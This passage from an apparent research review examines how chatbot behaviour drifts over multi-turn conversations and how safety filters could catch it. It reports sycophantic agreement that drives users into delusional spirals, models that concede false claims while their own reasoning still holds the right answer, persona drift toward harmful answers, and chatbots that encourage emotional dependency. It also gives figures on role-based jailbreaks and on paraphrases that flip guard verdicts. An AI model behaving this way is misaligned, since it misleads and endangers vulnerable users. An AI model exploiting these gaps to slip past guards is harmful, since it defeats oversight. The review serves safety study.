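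This apparent gradual drift may mostly reflect a slow change in what users write. Lu and colleagues used the content of each user message to predict the model's position in its next reply, and this explained 53% to 77% of the variation. The same messages explained only 10% of the change from the previous reply. This would be expected if the model largely takes up a new position in response to each message, because the change then also depends on the message before. Users also respond to the model's replies, so drift in either can cause further drift in the other.

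The published curves are averages over up to 100 conversations, which can hide jumps. If every conversation dropped suddenly once, at a random turn between 1 and 15, the average would still fall smoothly. In the individual conversations that Lu and colleagues plot, the decline is often slow, but they picked these as illustrations.

A model's distance from the assistant end of the axis is a rough predictor of harmful answers. In 2,750 conversations, Lu and colleagues first gave the model a role and an unrelated question, then asked harmful questions. Models further from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52), and models close to it very rarely did. But the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, and models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. A boundary at a fixed distance would therefore stop many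 harmless conversations.

Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor for the position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ for the position on it and τ for the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units along the axis. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues applied the formula at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the floor so that a quarter of the positions they had recorded lay below it.

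On 1,100 prompts that use a role to get harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best setting was chosen from these same results, so they are probably slightly inflated. Without capping, the prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. None of the four tests covers fiction or role-play, where limiting how far a model can depart from its usual character is most likely to hurt performance.

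When the researchers replayed the distressed user's messages unchanged, the capped model recognised the signs of serious distress. Capping keeps the position above the floor by construction in the layers where it applies. It uses no estimate of whether a reply will lead to harm, whereas barrier-based steering corrects activations according to a learned estimate of danger.

All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and none was a frontier model. Lu and colleagues also ran them without the written-out reasoning that most current models use, and recommend repeating the work on reasoning models.

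### Early shifts and lost instructions

*DIAL* (2026) includes a small test of how long a model keeps following an instruction. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, answered ten requests in one conversation, and the first message told it to bring a certain concept into its answer. Two judge models scored how strongly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.44 at turn 1, 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10, close to the 0.16 of a model given no instruction. When every message repeated the instruction, the score at turn 10 was still 1.27.

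The instruction's effect faded within ten turns, but almost two-thirds of the loss came between the first turn and the second. *DIAL* attributes the fading to attention decay, which can hardly explain such a large drop after a single exchange. The model may have read the instruction as applying only to the first request. The steering method proposed in *DIAL* also weakened over the ten turns, but a version trained on requests preceded by earlier conversation kept its overall score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

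In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions, using 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They copied a session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model typically answered that it had no preferences after the filler, but after hours of real work it might name Python and explain why. The most detailed part of the study used one session and 23 models, 17 of which shifted by at least 0.3 points on a three-point scale.

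The shift did not build up over time. In the full set of sessions, it was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. Some models changed almost at once and others after tens of steps. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. If the order hardly matters, the kind of text in the context explains the shift better than the path the session took. (In the 23-model comparison, every model read a session that a Claude model had written, so some of the others may have been imitating its style.)

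A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. Ding and colleagues found that, on strict formatting tasks, a reminder with the same structure but no mention of the model's character worked equally well, so they regard the reminder as a general reset. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 barely shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between the two.

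These results are less alarming because the average shift across all sessions was only 0.165 points according to the main judge model, and other judges disagreed even about its direction. Naming a favourite programming language is also harmless in itself. The practical problems Ding and colleagues found were replies that ignored a required format or ran far too long, and newer models often followed the format.

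Conversations without a human can also settle into a pattern. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 report that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in over 90% of conversations. It also cites work in which a model that kept paraphrasing the same text ended up alternating between two versions, so a system can settle into a cycle as well as at a fixed point.

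In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Replies from different models started out similar and then moved apart, each model towards its own region. To show that the regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they take a result above 1 as evidence of separation. But the result is always above 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Repeated runs, which ended in comparable regions, are better evidence, as are debates without assigned sides, where the models also moved apart.

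### Which movements give a warning

Early warning works best when behaviour changes slowly and its current level helps predict the next few turns. How well it predicts them depends on the share of a deviation that remains after one turn. Under a linear rule like the one Dongre and colleagues fitted, if 90% remains, the current value explains 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the variation three turns later. If 50% remains, it explains less than 2%, and if nothing remains, it explains none. Most of their fitted slopes imply that very little remains, so monitoring *D* would give almost no information about later turns.

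The therapy-like and philosophical conversations that Lu and colleagues studied are the best candidates for early warning, because the model drifts over many turns and nobody is trying to hide it. Since the model's position depends heavily on the latest message, a monitor should probably track changes in the user's messages as well as the model's replies. In coding sessions, the shift appears early and then stays roughly level, so a trend detector would miss it, but a single check near the beginning would catch most of it.

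Adversarial conversations are harder to classify. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both abrupt transitions and steady drift. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues traced, the model was already far from its usual character after the first message. Later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back, and it then refused a harmful question in half of the runs, after answering earlier ones every time. This was a real return to normal behaviour, but it happened because the user changed the subject, which an attacker has no reason to do.

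Engineers allow for sudden movements by keeping a margin from the unsafe region. If a gust can push a vehicle 2 metres sideways between two corrections, the vehicle has to stay more than 2 metres from the edge. For a chatbot, the margin would have to cover the largest shift that one message can cause. If a single message can take the model from its usual character into the unsafe region, no margin is wide enough. The filter then has to check each message before the model answers it, or the draft reply before the user sees it.

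## How user and model can escalate together

The rule that Dongre and colleagues fitted includes the model's state but not the user's. A filter that predicts where a conversation is going has to track both, because the user and model influence each other, and the pair can behave differently from either one alone.

The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users beyond what the facts support. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to training on human feedback, since people often reward replies they agree with. If a user mentions a false suspicion and the chatbot agrees, the user may take this as evidence and state the suspicion more firmly, and the chatbot may then agree with the firmer claim. Researchers call the extreme outcome a delusional spiral. The paper describes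 an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a model's agreement strengthens a user's belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which sycophantic models raised people's confidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but the rise did not differ significantly between an objective chatbot and a very sycophantic one. Those discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges, too few to test for a slow build-up.

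### A pair that grows when neither part does

Two equations show how such a build-up could work. The numbers are invented for illustration and not fitted to data:

next conviction = 0.8 × conviction + 0.3 × agreement

next agreement = 0.4 × conviction + 0.5 × agreement

Conviction is how firmly the user holds the belief, and agreement is how strongly the chatbot endorses it. Neither escalates alone, because each turn conviction would shrink by 20% with no agreement, and agreement would halve with no conviction.

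We can find the combined effect by holding one quantity fixed at a time. If conviction stayed at 1, agreement would settle at 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If agreement stayed at 0.8, conviction would settle at 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1.2. One pass around the loop therefore multiplies conviction by 1.2, a factor engineers call the loop gain. When the loop gain is above 1, as it is here, agreement and conviction both grow. Equivalently, the product of the two cross-influences, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, exceeds the product of the two losses, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

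If the chatbot's response to conviction is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the loop gain drops to 0.6, and conviction and agreement both shrink toward zero. The two versions are hard to tell apart early on. If conviction starts at 1 and agreement at 0, conviction is 0.8 after one turn in both versions. After two turns, it is 0.76 in the growing version and 0.70 in the shrinking one. In the growing version, conviction doesn't get back above 1 until turn 14, and from then on it doubles about every 26 turns.

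### Spirals in an ideal reasoner

Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who reasons perfectly but trusts the chatbot. She starts out 50% sure of a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion drawn at random according to her current belief, and the chatbot reports one of its two relevant facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, so each report multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false claim than against it, she is over 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

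In simulations, an impartial chatbot almost never caused a spiral. A chatbot that always flattered the user, inventing facts where necessary, caused one in half of the simulations. A chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user thought, caused fewer spirals than the flattering one at every rate of invention, so the feedback between user and chatbot does harm beyond that of the false statements.

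Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not end them. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts is supportive, which is 1 − 0.6², or 64% of the time. The user then moves away from the truth on average, although every statement she reads is true. Warning her about sycophancy helped too, but spirals stayed more common than with an impartial chatbot when between a tenth and half of the replies were sycophantic. Above that, she could usually tell. (She has no other source of information, so these rates are no guide to how often real people spiral.)

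Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, use a continuous equation, which for a user with no initial leaning is:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

*H* is the logarithm of the odds the user gives the false belief, so *H* = 0 means the user thinks it 50% likely. The gain *a* is the strength of the chatbot's echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, and *r* sets the strength of the pull back towards doubt. The belief fades if *a* is below 2*r*. Above that, it levels off because the pull towards doubt is proportional to sinh *H*, which grows much faster than *H*. With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the user settles at about 90% certainty.

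Dislodging the settled belief takes steady contrary evidence stronger than 0.90 in the equation's units, but 0.20 is enough while the user is still 55% sure. Ghosh and colleagues have not fitted the equation to any conversations, so the numbers only illustrate why a late correction might fail where an early one would have worked.

### Estimates from real chat logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a coupled model to 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. A language model marked the messages that endorsed a delusion, which made up 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots'. They then estimated how much each marked message raised the odds of another, and how quickly the effect faded. The strength of the effect is given in log-odds, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds.

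| Influence | Strength per message | Half-life (turns) | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A version without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs much worse. However, the largest influence on average was the chatbot's on itself, which roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. In the two-variable example, this influence is the 0.5 share of agreement that carries over to the next turn. Cutting it to 0.3 also stops the growth, because the product of the losses becomes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is more than 0.12. A chatbot that drops its own earlier mistakes could therefore break the loop even if it responds to the user as before. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether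 chatbots can recover after a bad reply.

The logs can't establish cause, because a conversation with someone absorbed in a theory for an hour will contain a run of marked messages on both sides, whoever is influencing whom. The labelling model was also given the three messages before each one it labelled, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. The participants came through media contacts or from a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots, and at least ten had mostly used GPT-4o.

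### An audit with simulated patients

Inducing delusions in people would be unethical, so most experiments use a language model as the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. It played each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, which made 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored every chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

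Scores rose as the conversations went on, steeply for mania and psychosis and more gradually for the other three conditions. Psychosis and mania also had the highest average scores, and obsessive-compulsive disorder had the lowest. Of the nine chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average of 1.02, almost the minimum. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst.

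Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four types by the course of their scores:

- Low risk: almost no escalation.
- Gradual escalation: concern builds up over the turns.
- Early escalation: concern appears after the first turn and stays high.
- Recovery: concern rises and then declines.

The groups overlap considerably. Of the group counts tried, four gave the best separation, 0.32 on a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1. Recovery still matters, because a rising score doesn't prove that the loop gain is above 1. In the version of the two-variable example that settles, agreement rises from 0 to 0.27 by turn 3 and then falls.

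They also tested an intervention. They found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7, replaced it with a safer one, and continued both versions. The next reply was less concerning, and over five turns the repaired version scored about 0.4 points lower, with no significant sign that the gap was closing. So the effect lasted, but it was small for a ten-point scale. The two-variable example also suggests that a single repair has limited value. Setting agreement to zero once, after the pair has been growing for a while, puts it back by about 13 turns, and then the growth resumes. Halving the chatbot's response to conviction ends the growth. (The audit did not compare early repairs with late ones, so it can't settle whether timing matters as much as it does in Ghosh and colleagues' equation.)

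The automated scores are moderately trustworthy. They correlated at 0.49 with ratings by 27 clinicians, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.41. A larger problem is that the simulated user had instructions to elicit failures, so some of the rise with turn number reflects the simulated user's persistence.

### Users who follow a script

When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 emotionally difficult ten-turn conversations, five times each, and used an automated tool to score all 2,100 replies out of 10. Empathy scores hardly differed between the models, ranging from 8.73 to 8.83. Scores for recognizing crises rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, but scores for the safety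 of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

Turn-by-turn scores showed larger differences. In a scenario where a 17-year-old discloses a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score averaged 6.76 over the conversation but dropped to 3.6 at turns 2 and 3. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In another scenario, where a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o fell from 10.0 at the first turn to 4.0 at the eighth. Across scenarios, scores were lowest around turns 6 and 7 and then recovered. The first author's company owns the scoring tool, and the scores had not been compared with human ratings.

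Every model received the same user messages, written in advance. This makes the comparison fair, but it means nothing the chatbot wrote could change what the user wrote next. The recovery after turn 7 may come from the scripts, which move towards a resolution at that point. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model write the user's messages but fixed their emotional course in five phases, from tentative to defiant. They found that chatbots failed more often as emotions escalated. Because the phase depends only on how far the conversation has progressed, their design can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a more hostile message.

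### Attachment under pressure

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage parasocial behaviour, in which a user treats a program as a friend or partner. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, among them a student with a homework question and a recently widowed retiree. Depending on the condition, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, did all three, or did none. With eight chatbots and five repetitions, this produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). The last three columns give the average change in score per turn when the user escalated in all three ways.

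| Model | Average score, all conditions | Treated as a person | Attachment | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.34 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
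| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.99 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.10 |

A chatbot whose score rose by 0.34 points per turn would cross the entire scale in nine turns. In both the Google and the xAI pair, the newer model's score rose faster than the older one's. With all three kinds of pressure combined, every chatbot except the two Claude models, six of the eight, scored significantly higher than with the control user.

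A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, but its highest average score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the first judge. In 7 of 24 planned comparisons, pressure raised one judge's score and lowered the other's. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

Singh and colleagues told the simulated user to keep escalating when the chatbot pushed back and never to gain insight from its replies. The user could give up only after repeated refusals. The per-turn changes therefore measure how a chatbot responds to rising pressure (the 0.4 in the two-variable example), but provide almost no information about how the chatbot's agreement affects the user (the 0.3). A worst-case user model has the same limitation, because its user escalates whatever the chatbot writes.

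### Sycophancy over 25 turns

Multi-turn tests of sycophancy have grown longer. SYCON Bench (2025) records when a model first abandons its position during five rounds of pushback. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this measure counts any change of mind as a failure, even though the user might have good reasons, and misses a model that gradually concedes ground without changing sides.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A simulated user holds a false belief or a stereotype, makes a new argument every turn and is not allowed to concede. On false beliefs, GPT-5.6 Terra had adopted the user's claim in 25% of conversations by turn 5 and in 65% by turn 25. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 42% to 74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51% to 97%. On stereotypes, the rates at turn 25 were 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 21% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

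Tang and colleagues rightly conclude that short tests underestimate the problem. But a cumulative collapse rate can only rise, so a rise doesn't show that continued pressure weakens a model. The rate among conversations that have not yet collapsed is a better test. For GPT-5.6 Terra, 27% of these collapsed between turns 5 and 10, but only 17% between turns 20 and 25. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell from 34% to 7%. Either the models don't weaken with time, or the questions on which they were weakest dropped out early and hid the effect.

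Models collapsed substantially more often when the simulated user responded to their arguments than when it followed a prepared script, so the model's influence on the user's next message makes a difference. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, which means the model had agreed in those cases without being persuaded.

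### Simulated users and real ones

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with one written by a simulator. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when the chatbot was wrong, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude models came closer to real users, so researchers can choose a better simulator by testing for this first.

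Other comparisons point to different errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and showed too little realistic frustration. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judges who read one dialogue at a time can miss such patterns. The clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study judged the simulated messages one at a time and gave them 4.15 out of 5 for realism.

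Researchers can avoid inventing users by testing models on recorded conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 test histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds no steady improvement in newer, larger or reasoning models. This is less encouraging than the clinical audit, in which newer versions generally did better. But a recorded user can't react to the tested model's new reply, so this method also tests only how the chatbot responds to the user.

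### Between conversations

None of these methods measures conviction directly. Mehta and colleagues' labels describe what people wrote, but someone may state a belief firmly to test the chatbot, or become more convinced without saying so. A chatbot could ask how sure the user is, though the answer may not be accurate.

People also change while they are away from the chatbot. A new chat usually clears the accumulated agreement but leaves the user's conviction where it was. In the growing version of the two-variable example, conviction then dips and takes 14 turns to recover. A real user may come back after talking to a friend or after a week without sleep, and the equations have no term for either. Singh and colleagues let their simulated users write as if days had passed, but the simulator made up whatever happened in between. The cases of harm that prompted their work often involved months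 of daily use. A filter would have to estimate the user's state again at the start of each conversation, when it has the least text to work from.

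## How the unsafe region is defined

Every method needs a failure set, which specifies what the filter should prevent. Most also need a margin function, a score that is negative inside that set and grows with the distance from it. For the car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle. When the car is 30 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second, the margin is 30 metres, but the safety value function is already −10 because it accounts for future motion. Designers choose the margin, which determines the value together with how the system moves, so a badly chosen margin makes the whole filter wrong.

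### True and inferred failure

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety in terms of people's needs, which they distinguish from people's values. An AI system should serve people's values as well as it can, but it must never violate their critical needs. The true failure set contains every state of the world and the person that violates a critical need, such as one in which the person is injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed.

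A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may get no sign of its effect on the reader. The filter therefore has to use an inferred failure set: the situations where, as far as the AI can tell, harm may have occurred. This set can miss harms the AI doesn't recognise, so the filter can work as designed while the user is harmed. It can also include harmless situations when the AI is unsure. For example, a chatbot that can't rule out a metal bowl has to count the popcorn conversation as a possible failure once the microwave is running, even if the bowl is glass.

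Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to specify needs:

| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | Fixed rules, which designers write down | Common sense, such as not wanting to be electrocuted |
| Particular to one person | Direct feedback, such as telling the chatbot about a severe allergy | Inference from behaviour, such as noticing that a topic distresses the user |

Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic trained from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But no list of rules will cover every hazard. A model with common sense can cover more cases. Direct feedback helps with a hazard such as an allergy only once the user thinks to mention it. Inferring hazards from the user's behaviour requires no disclosure, but a wrong guess moves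 the boundary of the unsafe region without the user's knowledge.

### Text, activations and outcomes

Most safeguards define failure by text. Hu and colleagues used a judge model's scores, and many chatbots rely on a guard model, a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. It is hard to predict consequences from text alone, so a guard model may pass a polite, well-written investment tip that costs the reader their savings.

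Guards also react to alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, one of the most accurate guards in the paper's other tests, flagged 23% of these requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but it did worse on collections that mixed safe and unsafe messages.

Classifiers that read a model's activations, often called probes, take little extra compute because the model already produces the activations. But their training examples still need labels, and these usually describe text. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which introduces BarrierSteer, uses labels from human annotators or automated classifiers. Like any filter limited to the conversation, a probe can't distinguish a glass bowl from a metal one if the child never mentions the material.

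Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes can learn something other than harmfulness from their labels. Their probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but caught at most 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, and sometimes none. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified most of them as harmless, so they had evidently learned how harmful requests are phrased. The probes also flagged harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), 40% to 80% of the time.

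Better training and a second check can reduce such errors. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with an ordinary classifier, and the combined system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found an attack that got the guarded model to answer all eight target questions in full detail.

Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes instead. In their shopping test, the margin is the user's budget minus the basket total. This is a real distance in dollars, so a 42-dollar basket on a 50-dollar budget has a margin of 8. The margin turns negative when the agent takes the basket over budget, even if its message is a harmless-looking "I've added the biscuits". But if the biscuits contain peanuts and the user is allergic, the margin stays positive as long as the basket is under budget. When the agent warns that the basket is 30 dollars over budget, the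 margin is −30, but the user loses nothing if the agent removes items before paying. Pandya and colleagues also point out that their training requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. That is easy for a shopping basket, but nobody has such a simulator for the effects of advice on a marriage.

### Where a reply went wrong

People usually label whole replies, but a token-level filter needs a label for every token. Tran and colleagues give each token the label of its reply. If the harm in a 300-token reply begins at token 201, two-thirds of the "unsafe" examples contain nothing harmful, and the classifier may learn to flag the topic or the opening words rather than the harm.

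In control terms, to label the first 200 tokens unsafe because they led to harm is to confuse the failure set with the backward reachable tube. The tokens belong in the tube only if no continuation could have avoided the harm, and a single bad reply can't establish that. The label might still be useful as an early warning.

Other projects try to locate the turning point:

- *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) labels tokens unsafe only from the point where the harm begins. In the first phase of training, tokens within 16 places of that point count five times as much as the others.
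- *Kelp* (2025) has labels only for whole replies, so it assumes that a harmful reply starts out harmless and ends up harmful.
- *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes completing a reply from each of its tokens in turn. The unsafe part begins at the first token where the completions and a separate judge model both indicate harm.
- Cunningham and colleagues keep one label per exchange but average the probe's scores over a window of tokens and give the most telling tokens more weight. The probe can then rate an opening as harmless even if the exchange turns harmful later.

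*NExT-Guard* (2026) compares where guards intervene in 300 replies with where annotators marked the first harmful token. Two guards trained on token labels tended to intervene before the marked token, which the paper attributes to overreaction to keywords. However, every reply in the sample turned harmful, so the test can't show whether an early intervention was a false alarm or a correct prediction.

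### Whether the score is a distance

A guard's score of 0.9 represents 90% confidence that a text is unsafe. Even if that confidence is justified, the score doesn't measure how many turns the conversation is from harm or how much it would have to change to become harmful.

The guards' confidence also changes abruptly. Lek and colleagues showed guards a prompt a little at a time and found that many jumped from low scores to near certainty when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. Moving the phrase to another part of the prompt could reverse the classification. Their own guard compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Its scores rose more smoothly, and its confidence was off by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for Qwen3Guard.

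Small changes of wording can carry a reply across the boundary without changing its meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give the example of two refusals. A guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41, which counts as unsafe. They tested six openly available guards on sets of paraphrases and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict:

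| Guard's rating of the original reply | Share of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 36% to 75% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently safe | Under 1% |

The figures for confidently unsafe replies include exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that some guards had rated only a handful of replies that way. Training the guards to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the variation by about 58%. But when the researchers rewrote replies in unfamiliar styles such as pirate talk, the larger version of Llama Guard reversed 10% of its confidently safe verdicts after this training, up from 6% before.

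*ProbGuard* (2026) gives the score a clearer meaning by defining risk as the probability that the rest of the reply will be unsafe, which it estimates from sampled continuations. This probability is still not a distance from the unsafe region.

Robotics researchers have a similar problem with classifiers, whose output barely changes far from an obstacle but changes steeply at its edge. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) replaced such a classifier with a learned barrier function in a simulated robot arm. The arm succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, versus 63.6% for the best of 35 versions with a classifier. With randomly placed obstacles, the barrier's success rate fell to 33.0%. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this drop to the training examples, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and visited different states from the corrected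 planner.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, show how the shape of the margin affects the value function. They proved that, under certain conditions,

*L*_value ≤ *L*_margin × max(1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ*L*_f))

Each *L* is the steepest rate at which a function changes. *L*_f is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.9 and *L*_f = 1.05, the value function can be at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin. The inequality shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a smooth margin is also necessary, which the inequality does not show, but in their simulated car, a steep margin meant the filter could not distinguish safer actions from riskier ones until the last moment.

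They also smoothed the margin by penalising steep changes in it during training. This let them keep using yes-or-no labels, which are much easier for people to give than estimates of distance. With this penalty and training on a wider range of actions, a robot completed its task safely 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a filter that switches abruptly to a fallback.

The same trick might give guards smoother scores, but the proof probably won't apply. It requires γ*L*_f to be below 1, so two similar states must not move apart too quickly, but two conversations that differ only in the words "microwave-safe" can be far apart one turn later.

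### When a ranking is enough

Some filters don't need a state's true distance from the boundary, only a score that ranks states correctly near it. A switch that intervenes only when the score reaches zero uses just the sign of the score, and a system that picks the safest of several draft replies uses just the order of their scores.

A barrier function also uses the size of the score. With α at 0.3, Miyaoka and Inoue's rule lets a score of 0.6 fall as far as 0.42. If every score is cubed, the signs and rankings stay the same, but the rule now blocks any drop from 0.6 to below 0.53 on the original scale. Both versions keep the score above zero, so the scale affects how early the filter intervenes but not which boundary it protects. Designers can correct for this by adjusting α, provided the scale is consistent across conversations. If a score of 0.4 is nearly harmless in conversations about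 cooking but close to unsafe in those about medicines, no single α will suit both.

A ranking is therefore enough if zero is in the right place and the order is reliable among the replies the filter chooses between. Zero has to mark the last point at which harm is avoidable, so a classifier that detects harm already present puts it too late. Guards rank messages well overall. Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking score in Lek and colleagues' comparison, although its confidence was often misplaced. But the paraphrase tests show that the order is unreliable among ambiguous replies, where a filter depends on it most.

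### Who is asking, and who decides

The boundary also depends on the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a class of replies that are safe for the general population but put a particular group at risk. Advice to skip meals, for instance, is more dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on the user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The answers averaged about 5 when the judge had no information about the user. When it also read a profile of the user, the same answers got about 3 for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. Including as many as five personal facts in the question helped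 but didn't close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the facts most relevant to safety. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because nobody checked the judge against human ratings, and reading a list of someone's problems might lower its score for almost any advice.

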